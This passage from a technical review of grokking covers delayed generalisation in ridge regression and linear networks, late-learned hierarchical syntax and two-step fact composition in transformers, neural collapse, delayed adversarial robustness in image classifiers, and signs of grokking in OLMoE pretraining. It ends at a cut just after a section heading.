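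Let θ be how far the model has learned the core feature, from 0 to 1, and ε the strength of the signal. After the nuisance weights have settled, and without weight decay, θ grows at the rate

2εq · θ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the labels' variation that the nuisance features cannot fit. If there were no nuisance features, q would be 1. With n = 400 and d = 360, one of the cases they simulate, q is about 1 − 360/400, or 0.1. Memorising has then removed nine tenths of the error that would otherwise drive the model to learn the core feature, so the model learns it about ten times more slowly. With 395 nuisance features, the factor is about 80.

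Memorising comes first in this model and causes the delay. The model can generalise without weight decay, and too much of it prevents generalisation. If the weight decay strength α is at least about εq, the core feature disappears from the final solution. Memorising lowers q, so less weight decay is then enough to remove the core feature.

Xu, Vardi and Safran prove that even ridge regression can grok, in a setting where the overfitting neither helps nor hinders learning. The model has many more weights than training examples, the targets contain no noise, and the weights start at random values. As in Advani and Saxe's frozen subspace, the training data affect the weights only along the directions in which the examples vary. Along all other directions, only weight decay changes the weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηα at each step, where η is the learning rate and α is the strength of the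 weight decay. If α is small, the model fits the training set quickly while its random starting weights still spoil its predictions on new cases.

Their standard experiment has 1,000 weights and 100 examples, with η = 1 and α = 0.0001. Their bound implies that the model fits the training set to within an error of 0.01 in roughly 1,500 steps. At that point, about 900 of the 1,000 directions still have their random starting weights, which add about 0.9 to the error on new cases. This contribution shrinks by a factor of (1 − 0.0001)² per step, so it takes about 22,500 steps to reach 0.01. It takes about 2,250 steps with ten times as much weight decay, and about 225,000 with a tenth as much. Larger starting weights also lengthen the delay, but only logarithmically.

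This experiment is a modest example of learning a rule, because the true outputs are so small that always predicting zero gives an error of 0.001, well below the target of 0.01. The long wait is therefore the time that weight decay takes to erase the random starting weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran note that, when weight decay is small, the final solution is the one that gradient descent would reach without weight decay if it started from zero weights. A model that starts there can thus reach the same solution without the delay.

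They saw the settings have similar effects in a two-layer network that learned to output zero. Their theorem does not cover noisy targets, and with noise, choosing an arbitrarily small weight decay, as they do, might prevent generalisation entirely.

Test error can improve late in training even when memorisation is impossible. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on 25 examples. The targets were partly random, and a linear network of this size could not store them. The task had a strong and a weak feature, and the network started out having learned only the strong one. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply until the two were nearly equal.

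This happened because weight decay created a barrier. To learn the weak feature, the network had to pass through states with a higher penalised loss, and it did so only when random variation between batches of examples pushed it across. In a related experiment with more data, a network that started in the trapped state needed about 5,500 epochs to escape, while one that started with ordinary random weights learned both features in about 10.

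Ersoy and Wiesner take this as evidence that grokking does not require memorisation. But they trapped the network deliberately, and its training error also fell when it escaped, so it had not yet fitted its training data as well as it could. The escape therefore resembles grokking but does not meet the usual definition.

A linear classifier can also generalise late under plain gradient descent without weight decay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies data that a boundary through the origin separates perfectly. If one class has more of the examples closest to this boundary, training shifts the learned boundary away from the origin. The constant that causes the shift stays bounded while the other weights grow like log t, as in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, so the shift fades very slowly. The delay comes from an imbalance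 in the training data, and the classifier does not have to replace stored answers.

### When the general rule never arrives

Some networks memorise and never generalise, however long they train. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, this happens when there are more nuisance features than examples, the signal is weak and there is little weight decay. The nuisance features then fit all the labels, so no error remains to drive learning of the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance level, 50%.

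*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) reports a similar outcome in transformers trained to add and subtract single digits. The training set contained 196 of the 200 possible problems and left out the four that combine 5 and 7. A network with about 1,500 weights solved all four. Three larger networks, with about 5,000 to 10.6 million weights, learned the training problems perfectly but failed on all four held-out problems. The largest still failed after 1.5 million steps. Barron and White conclude that memorisation can be a stable end state as well as a temporary one.

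Early in training, the network with about 5,000 weights briefly got a couple of the held-out sums right, then got them wrong again. Here, some ability to generalise came before the memorised solution, and an earlier checkpoint would have been slightly better.

However, four held-out problems are very few, and the smallest network had not learned arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions. The main experiments also used a learning rate a thousand times smaller for the largest network than for the others. If the long run kept that rate, its 1.5 million steps may amount to less training than the same number of steps at the higher rate.

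A larger model can also fail to generalise where a smaller one generalises at once. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a linear model to compute a − b modulo 97 from 3,763 pairs. The inputs were waves like those in the addition algorithm, and one of them was enough to give the right answer. With 1,089 waves, the model got every held-out pair right. Its best held-out accuracy fell to 91% with 2,401 waves, 18.5% with 4,225, and under 7% with about 1.7 times as many waves as training pairs. The model never memorised first and generalised later.

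The extra waves are unrelated to the answer across the whole table, but in a limited sample they become correlated with the useful one. Part of the signal then lies along directions with small eigenvalues, where ridge regression shrinks it nearly to zero. The solution that minimises the penalised loss is therefore wrong, and longer training only brings the model closer to it. When Kam and colleagues kept only 1,089 of the 4,225 waves, accuracy returned to 100%.

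This limits how widely Xu, Vardi and Safran's result applies but does not contradict it, because their theorem requires sufficiently weak weight decay. Kam and colleagues tested only one strength, 0.01, and expect the delay to reappear as weight decay approaches zero.

### What remains after the overfitting phase

Even if a network can learn the rule without overfitting first, overfitting might still lead it to a better version of the rule. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that had grokked with networks that had learned steadily. On the Ising task, both kinds relied on the energy of a snapshot, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. On modular addition, both used waves, and individual units concentrated on single frequencies to a similar degree (average scores of 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning).

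They did find a difference in how efficiently the networks stored these features. For modular addition, networks that started with small weights and learned steadily could have more of their weights removed without losing accuracy. With stronger weight decay, one such network lost only 5% of its accuracy when they removed 95% of its weights, although its wave structure was already breaking down. The advantage disappeared when they used 200 examples per training step instead of 64, and it did not occur on the Ising task. So the overfitting phase gave no visible benefit on either task.

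The two tasks also differed in whether the network showed internal progress while test accuracy was flat. In modular addition, the internal measures showed progress towards the rule, as Nanda and colleagues had found. In the Ising task, Manning-Coe and colleagues found no sign of development before the network generalised. Their measures might have missed it, but detectable progress does not always come before generalisation.

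Whether the overfitting phase is harmless also depends on whether the network keeps memorised answers alongside the general rule. Wrong training labels make this easier to test, because a correct rule cannot produce them. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) takes this approach with algorithmic datasets. The four-cluster network with flipped labels, described earlier, shows that memorised answers and a general rule can coexist, though coexistence can limit test accuracy, as in Varma and colleagues' semi-grokked networks.

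## Sentence structure and multi-step reasoning learned late in training

In the modular arithmetic experiments, early stopping with enough patience would have kept a network that had learned the general rule, because validation accuracy eventually rose. But a network trained on sentences can replace a crude rule with a correct one while its validation accuracy stays flat and nearly perfect, so early stopping with more patience would still miss the change. Networks that have to combine two stored facts also learn to do so late, and they never learn some combinations.

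### Two rules for forming a question

To turn an English statement into a question, one can move an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. When a statement has two auxiliaries, a simple linear rule is to move whichever comes first. The correct rule in English is hierarchical: move the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause, wherever it stands. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give these examples:

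| | Both rules agree | The rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Linear rule | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements of the first kind into questions and tested them on statements of the second kind. In another task, tense inflection, the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense and must choose between verb forms such as "smiles" and "smile". The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun before it, and the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject. After "My zebra behind the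 peacocks", the linear rule wrongly gives "smile". Both rules again fit all the training examples. Each task had 100,000 examples for training, 1,000 for in-distribution validation and 10,000 for out-of-distribution testing.

Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten random starts at each depth. They compared test accuracy at the point where early stopping on in-distribution validation accuracy would have halted training with test accuracy at the end of training. Between those two points, average test accuracy rose from under 40% to nearly 90% on question formation and from under 50% to nearly 80% on tense inflection. They call this late improvement structural grokking. They also saw it on a third task, in which networks had to close nested brackets in patterns that were not in the training data.

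These averages are for the depth that worked best on each task, so they are somewhat optimistic. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) repeated the two sentence tasks with five random starts and averaged roughly 75% on each. Some networks reached 100% and others stayed lower. The late improvement therefore replicates, but an individual run may not show it in full.

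### Why validation accuracy missed the change

A network that always follows the linear rule gets every validation sentence right and every test sentence wrong, while one that always follows the hierarchical rule gets every sentence in both sets right. Validation accuracy therefore does not show which rule a network has learned.

More patience would not have solved this, because early stopping does not count a tie as an improvement. It keeps the checkpoint at which validation accuracy first reached its maximum, even if the run continues for another 200,000 steps. A larger validation set of the same kind of sentence would not have helped either, because the problem was the stopping signal. Detecting the change required sentences on which the two rules disagree.

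At the early-stopping point, validation accuracy had levelled off but was not falling, and the networks handled new sentences of familiar kinds well, so they were not overfitting in the sense of doing worse on held-out data. The experiment is strong evidence that early stopping can end training before a network learns an abstraction, but it provides little evidence about whether an overfitting phase is harmless or necessary.

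A flat validation curve is also not evidence that the network will later learn a better rule, as Barron and White's long training run on arithmetic showed.

### Depth and tree structure

On both sentence tasks, most networks of intermediate depth eventually passed 80% test accuracy. Very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did.

Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would explain the difference. In all the networks, the weights grew and attention became sparser, meaning that each word drew more heavily on only a few others. The shallow networks had the largest weights and the sparsest attention but never learned the hierarchical rule, so neither property predicts whether a network will learn it.

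Tree-structuredness was more informative. This score measures how closely a computation that joins words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, as in a syntax tree, can approximate a network's processing of a sentence. The score rose during training in networks of every depth and was highest at the depth that generalised best. Murty and colleagues computed it on training sentences, so it requires no examples on which the rules disagree.

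The trees that best matched each network's processing were close to correct syntax even in networks that failed the test. The successful networks differed in that their processing followed a tree more closely. This correlation, found across a few depths on two tasks, doesn't show that tree-like processing causes a network to learn the hierarchical rule, or when in a run the change will happen.

### The training objective also matters

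Earlier studies had reported test accuracies below 20% on these tasks and concluded that ordinary transformers do not learn hierarchical rules. Murty and colleagues attributed the low accuracies to early stopping and to networks that were too shallow or too deep. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the training objectives also differed. The earlier studies used a sequence-to-sequence objective, in which the loss covers only the words of the question. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network has to predict every word of the statement as well.

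Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, usually training for 300,000 steps. Almost every combination reached close to 100% in-distribution accuracy, but only language modelling consistently gave high accuracy on the out-of-distribution test sentences. For question formation, they also varied the depth, width and number of attention heads for the other four objectives. None matched language modelling's 76% average. The closest objective reached 60%, and it differs from language modelling only in leaving the statement out of the loss.

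Long training with the earlier objective did not fix the earlier failures, so they had at least one cause besides early stopping. This does not undermine Murty and colleagues' main comparison, because they compared two points in the same runs and the objective did not change.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the training objective matters because a hierarchical grammar is often the simplest description of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary. They found that transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on datasets where a hierarchical grammar balanced simplicity and fit better than a linear one, but not in a case where the linear grammar balanced them better.

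### Both rules inside one network

A network can contain the hierarchical rule well before its answers follow it. Ahuja and colleagues showed this by switching off some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, and leaving all other weights unchanged. They used 100 test sentences to choose which heads to keep. After about 9,000 training steps, the full network got 5% of the question-formation test right, but with only a subset of its heads it got 100%. With a different subset, it followed the linear rule perfectly from about step 6,000. Both subsets remained for most of the run, even after the full network favoured the hierarchical rule.

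The method found no subset of heads that follows the hierarchical rule in untrained networks, or in networks whose training data included examples that fit only the linear rule. This suggests that the rule was not created by using test sentences to choose the heads. In networks with a single head per layer, the method found neither rule, although these networks averaged about 70% on the test.

Late training therefore seems to change which rule controls the answers more than it builds the hierarchical rule from scratch. As in the adding network that Nanda and colleagues studied, part of the general solution forms while it has little visible effect on the network's behaviour.

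The delay can also be avoided. When Ahuja and colleagues supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule, networks generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps. No subset of attention heads followed the linear rule, so the networks did not need to learn the wrong rule first.

### How the data decide between the rules

Even without such direct hints, the training data strongly influence which rule the network learns. In half of the question-formation dataset, the network has to repeat a statement instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements are centre-embedded, with a clause such as "who doesn't sing" separating the subject from its verb. The network has therefore seen sentences like the test statements during training, but has never had to turn them into questions.

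Qin and colleagues varied the copied statements and trained 50 networks on each version of the data. When no copied statements were centre-embedded, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule, but most did when all of them were. This makes sense because a language model can use the nearest noun as a good guide to the verb's form when a sentence's extra clauses all come at the end, but a centre-embedded clause puts other nouns between the subject and its verb.

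Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made training unstable. In many runs, test accuracy swung up and down until the end, while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. Runs that settled ended near either 100% or 0%, and with some mixtures, runs on the same data reached both outcomes from different random starts. Training longer does not reliably fix this, because a later checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one and validation accuracy would not show it.

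The variety of sentence structures matters too. Qin and colleagues used only centre-embedded copies and varied the number of distinct syntax trees among them:

| Distinct syntax trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule works only for structures in the training set |
| 5–20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable use of the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking happens when some training sentences favour the linear rule and others favour the hierarchical one. Without this competition, a network learns one of the rules straight away. The competition is realistic, since natural text also contains both kinds of sentence. But their sentences come from a simple artificial grammar with a 72-word vocabulary, so the results may not hold for natural text.

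### Combining two stored facts

Language models often have to combine facts they learned separately. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers can learn to do this without writing out the intermediate step.

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 "atomic" facts. Two atomic facts that share an entity, as Michelle is shared above, give an "inferred" fact. The training set contained all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, but 5% of the atomic facts were left out of every inferred fact in training. The researchers could then test the network in-distribution, on new combinations of the other 95%, and out-of-distribution, on combinations of the 5%, which had appeared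 in training only on their own.

An eight-layer transformer trained on 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps. Its in-distribution accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Unlike the validation accuracy in structural grokking, in-distribution accuracy reflected the improvement, so a stopping rule with enough patience could have tracked it. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero through two million steps.

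The delay depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts. At a ratio of 18, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so it had no separate memorising phase. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not change the pattern. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that grokking depends on a critical dataset size.

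Their own explanation still resembles that of Varma and colleagues, in which weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights. A network that memorises has to store every inferred fact separately. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, one for each step. We can count the facts that each method would store for 2,000 entities:

| Inferred facts per atomic fact | Facts stored by memorising | Facts stored by combining |
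|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | Up to 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | Up to 78,000 |
| 18 | 724,000 | Up to 78,000 |

Doubling the number of entities doubles all these numbers, which leaves the comparison unchanged. In modular addition, a larger training set increases only the resources needed for memorising, so the two results are compatible. Because every entity has 20 facts however many entities there are, a fixed ratio here also means a fixed share of all possible inferred facts, which makes it similar to the share of the addition table used for training.

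### Why composition fails where comparison succeeds

Wang and colleagues traced how the network combines facts by translating its internal activity at each layer into the nearest word. They also replaced parts of that activity with values from a slightly different question to see whether the answer changed. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the linking entity (Michelle in the example). The upper layers then use that entity to look up the second fact.

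Michelle's counterpart was already readable in the middle of the network when training accuracy first levelled off, but its influence on the answer was small and grew during the long period of further training. The network therefore seems to have mostly stored the answers to whole two-step questions at first, and only later learned to take the second step.

This circuit also explains the out-of-distribution failure. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, but training does not push the network to store a copy there if the fact never appears as a second step. Longer training does not add that copy, so early stopping did not cause the failure. When Wang and colleagues let layers share weights, out-of-distribution accuracy improved.

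In a comparison task, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for each of 1,000 entities. It had to determine which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, or whether they were equal. Again it generalised only long after fitting the training set, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. It looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper ones. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and can compare facts that it learned only individually.

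Late generalisation can extend further beyond the training data on one task than on another. Both networks learned a method that works for new combinations of practised facts, but only the network trained to compare could apply its method to every fact it had stored, including those it had not practised.

### How far two-step reasoning extends

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test for composition used unpractised facts in both steps. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment and tested the steps separately. "Practised" facts in the table appear in two-step training questions, and "unpractised" facts appear only on their own:

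| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Learned after memorisation |
| Unpractised | Practised | Learned later still |
| Practised | Unpractised | Not learned |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Not learned |

The network therefore extended its method to some unpractised facts, but more slowly. A stopping rule based on accuracy on practised facts could have ended training before this happened. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry between the steps and finds that a looped network, which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly, can overcome the failure on the second step.

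Ye and colleagues also removed certain facts from the second step of all training questions but kept them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, so even practising a fact in the first step did not teach the network to use it in the second.

Another of their results shows that internal measures can mislead. They could read the linking entity from the network's activity for 92% of practised facts while the network was still memorising and could not yet answer new questions. The information was present, but the network was not using it properly. Success was associated with the network representing the same linking entity in a similar way whichever question led to it.

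The division into two stages may not hold in large language models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites later work in which the answer became readable at an earlier layer than the linking entity.

### Whether the long wait is worth it

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better data could replace the extra training. It used transformers that share weights between layers, trained on the same kind of artificial facts. When the training set contained few examples of how to combine facts, a network fitted it by about 100,000 steps, but its accuracy on facts it had not practised stabilised only after a million steps.

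They then added training questions that paired each unpractised fact with ordinary facts, once in each position. Within 300,000 steps, this network answered the test questions through the linking entity, as the grokked network had. It was also equally good at using new facts later, so the grokked network's long plateau had brought no lasting benefit in this setting. They conclude that a long run can make up for missing examples, but that with enough examples, training can stop once the network has fitted its training data.

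The type of added data mattered. When He and colleagues added examples of the unpractised facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the networks did not reach the correct answers through the linking entity. They call this "fake" grokking. These networks could memorise new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Researchers have also tried to induce grokking on questions about real text by adding synthetic facts to raise the ratio of inferred to atomic ones. Fake grokking is a reason for caution about those results, because high accuracy alone does not show that a network's way of combining facts will carry over to new ones.

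Even the networks with the intended circuit had only partly learned to compose facts. After further training on 2,000 new facts, they could use a new fact immediately in the first step of reasoning but not in the second. Most of these results apply only to networks with shared weights, and He and colleagues tested only a few ways of adding data.

### Rare kinds of example

Late generalisation can also happen because some kinds of example are rare in the training data. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) built an artificial dataset with four classes, each made up of two subclasses. All the subclasses were equally far apart, so learning one revealed no more about the other in its class than about those in other classes. They then reduced the number of training examples from one subclass in each class.

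When they removed those subclasses, test accuracy stayed on a low plateau. When they kept even 1% of the usual number of examples, the network first fitted its training set and then, much later, generalised to the rare subclasses. In a second dataset, subclasses of the same class lay close together, and the network generalised late even to subclasses missing from training. The related subclasses supplied the information the missing examples would have provided.

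This kind of learning would barely change accuracy on an ordinary validation set. With 4,000 training examples and rare subclasses reduced to 1%, each rare subclass has about 10 examples and each common one about 990. Rare cases also make up 1% of a validation set drawn from the same data. If the network went from getting all of them wrong to all of them right, validation accuracy would rise by one percentage point, while accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each subclass would rise by 50. A stopping rule that ignores small improvements, or whose validation set contains no rare cases, would miss the change.

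Carvalho and colleagues argue that a difference between training and test data causes grokking, and that small training sets cause it only by creating such a difference. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they multiplied all the starting weights by eight, and *Omnigrok* showed that large starting weights can delay generalisation on their own. Under-sampling affected whether and how strongly their networks grokked, but it may not have been enough without the large weights. They suggest designing better stopping rules using knowledge of how classes and subclasses are related, but they could not predict how long a network must train before it generalises.

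## Internal change after the training loss levels off

The transformers in the last section learned artificial sentences and invented facts. Researchers have also looked for late changes in more ordinary networks, mainly image classifiers that have already fitted their training sets. One group has looked for them in a large language model during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

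### Neural collapse

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and its last layer uses them to choose a class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these features in three standard network designs on seven image datasets. They trained for 300 or 350 epochs, well past the point where the training error reached zero. Four changes tended to occur together, which they call neural collapse:

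1. The features of all training images in a class contract towards their average, the class mean.
2. The class means settle at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's decisions come to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

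With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), so three classes end up 120 degrees apart and ten classes about 96 degrees apart. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the last layer has the widest-margin boundaries of Soudry and colleagues' theorem, contraction and even spacing together imply the aligned weights and the nearest-mean rule. The process is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its signs appear before the training error reaches zero.

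Papyan and colleagues claim that training into this phase makes networks more accurate and more robust. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset between the epoch when training error effectively reached zero and the last epoch. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the largest gain was 3.0 points. Two of the three declines were on ImageNet, where one network fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. They measured robustness as the smallest change to an image that altered the network's decision, as a fraction of the image's overall size. This fraction grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few combinations account for most of the average improvement.

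These gains may overstate the benefit of neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues tried up to 25 learning rates for each combination and kept the one with the best test accuracy in the last epoch, which favours runs that end well. They also cut the learning rate tenfold at two points in each run, so some of the late improvement may come from smaller steps. Finally, they compared the last epoch with the first epoch that had zero training error, but early stopping might keep a different checkpoint.

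### Collapse on new images and new tasks

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked whether the features of test images also contract. They measured the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between class means, which is near zero when collapse is complete. The ratio usually became very small for training images but stayed well above zero for test images on every dataset they tried. They concluded that neural collapse mainly describes how a network fits its training data.

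They also argue that collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for good predictions. One can construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training set but guesses at random on new images. A network trained for less than one epoch does not collapse, because it never fits its training set closely, yet earlier experiments found that such networks can be as accurate as those that fit their training data exactly.

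Collapse can make the features less useful for another task. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, and the features of every image end up at one of two points. A new classifier that uses these features can tell the groups apart but not the kinds within them. If the kinds are equally common, it can identify the kind correctly for at most 20% of images.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They trained a ResNet18 to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints, and then trained each checkpoint further to recognise the eight individual classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the original training set reached lower accuracy on the new task. They saw the same pattern in a network that first learned to separate odd from even digits and then had to recognise all ten. An earlier checkpoint was the better starting point in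 these experiments, apparently because longer training erased some differences within each group that no longer helped to lower the training loss.

### Testing collapse and flatness separately

Solutions with good test accuracy are often also flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Collapse and flatness both tend to appear late in training, so an ordinary run does not show which of them matters. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) used the long delay in grokking to separate the two in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*.

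Flatness was measured in the last layer. For a single weight w, the measure is w² multiplied by the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, and smaller values mean a flatter solution. Doubling a weight and halving the feature it multiplies leaves the network's answers unchanged, and the factor w² keeps the measure unchanged too. The full version adds up similar terms for all pairs of classes.

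In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, the features began to collapse while the network was still memorising. The flatness measure stayed high during that phase and dropped sharply only when validation accuracy rose. Timing alone doesn't establish a cause, so Han and colleagues also intervened on each property:

| Change to the training objective | Network and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
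| Reward features for spreading out within classes | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Little collapse, but normal validation accuracy and flatness |
| Reward sharp solutions throughout training | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | About 60% validation accuracy, compared with 78% normally |
| Reward sharp solutions throughout training | Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | About 38%, compared with 43% normally |

When the reward for sharpness was removed partway through training, validation accuracy rose steeply, as in grokking. On CIFAR-10, the flatness measure fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training.

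The evidence that collapse is unnecessary is strong, because a single network that generalises without it is enough to show this. The evidence that flatness is necessary is weaker. A network that classifies 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly has generalised considerably, since guessing would give 10%. The experiments therefore suggest that flatness is needed for the best accuracy, not for generalisation as such. The reward for sharpness also works against the ordinary loss, because it has an effect only while the network's predictions are uncertain, and the ordinary loss pushes them towards certainty. It may therefore hold back learning for reasons unrelated to sharpness. After removing the reward, Han and colleagues also applied standard regularisation to help the networks recover. They sometimes call flatness only "potentially necessary".

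Han and colleagues prove that complete neural collapse leads to flatness, which helps explain why the two usually appear together. Suppose there are k classes, each class mean lies at distance M from the common centre, and the last-layer weights are s times the centred class means. The flatness measure is then at most

s² · k³ · M⁴ · e^(−sM²k/(k − 1))

With ten classes and M = 1, this limit is about 1.5 when s is 10 and about 0.00009 when s is 20. The measure can therefore approach zero because larger last-layer weights have made the network more confident, even if its features have not improved. Han and colleagues accept that a flat solution can still generalise badly if the features of the training examples do not represent those of new cases.

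In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (2024), Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues looked for other internal changes that coincide with late generalisation, this time in image classification. They first tested the idea that grokking is a change from lazy to rich training. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how small changes to the weights would alter the network's outputs and stays nearly constant in lazy training. The kernel changed substantially well before test accuracy rose, so rich training had begun while the network still generalised badly.

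Manifold capacity, roughly the number of categories that a linear classifier could separate for each dimension of the features, did change at the same time as test accuracy. It rose quickly when the network grokked, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such sharp rise when generalisation was not delayed. This shows that changes in the features are not necessarily useful. But manifold capacity itself measures how easily categories can be separated, so it may describe the improvement in accuracy more than it explains it.

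### Robustness that arrives after accuracy

*Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that researchers had not seen grokking on standard image test sets in ordinary training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) asked whether a different set of test cases would reveal a delayed improvement. They used adversarial examples, made by repeatedly adjusting a test image in the direction that raises the network's loss, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. They made new examples after each training step, so the attack always targeted the current network.

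A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist these attacks only after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. Humayun and colleagues call this late improvement delayed robustness. It occurred with weights that started at their normal size, whereas *Omnigrok* produced its delay by enlarging the starting weights. Humayun and colleagues also found delayed robustness in simpler image networks and in a small language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. To attack the language model, they altered the numbers that represent the characters inside the network.

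Their explanation relies on many networks being piecewise linear. A ReLU, the most common type of unit, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged when it is positive. Each unit therefore has a boundary in the space of possible images where it switches on or off, and between these boundaries the whole network is linear. Humayun and colleagues estimated how many boundaries cross a small neighbourhood around each image. In several networks this number fell, rose and fell again, and the final fall began around when robustness started to improve. The boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near where the network's decision changes. This made the network smoother around each image, so a small change to the image was less likely to change the network's answer.

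If this is right, a stopping rule based on ordinary validation accuracy would end training before the network became robust. However, Humayun and colleagues found no delayed robustness in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer using averages over the current batch of examples. ResNets normally include it, but Humayun and colleagues had to leave it out to see the effect. Papyan and colleagues did measure late gains in robustness in networks with batch normalisation, but they used a different attack.

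The attack can also make a network look more robust than it is. It follows the gradient of the loss, which softmax collapse can reduce to exactly zero, and it then fails even if a small harmful change to the input exists. Late robustness is therefore most convincing when it also holds against attacks that do not use this gradient. According to Communications of the ACM, existing techniques can make a network robust in fewer training steps, though they require a lot of computation.

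### A language model trained in almost one pass

Image classifiers see each training example many times, but large language models often see most of their text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these conditions in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published checkpoints from its training. They took ten equally spaced checkpoints and examined four subjects: mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. For each subject they compared texts from the training data with benchmark questions:

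1. They recorded each text's loss at every checkpoint. A text counts as "memorised" from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value.
2. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on the questions. A question counts as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly almost every time.
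3. They grouped the texts by when they were memorised and the questions by when they were learned. They then matched the groups one to one so that the texts and questions in each pair were as similar in meaning as possible overall.

In the four mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, the loss on the texts levelled off first and accuracy on the matching questions jumped later. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call the delayed jump local grokking because different groups go through it at different times.

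They also looked for an internal change during the delay. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. For each text, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily used experts in every layer, and measured this route in two ways:

- Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list of experts into another's. It fell after memorisation, which means that texts on the same subject came to use more similar experts.
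- Pathway consistency compares the experts that a single text uses in neighbouring layers, using the weights by which the router recognises each expert. It rose after memorisation, so the route became smoother from layer to layer.

Pathway distance did not show the same steady fall for texts from different subjects, so the model was not just sending everything to the same experts. Pathways converged fastest in the early layers but became more varied in the last layer.

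### Whether the delay is grokking

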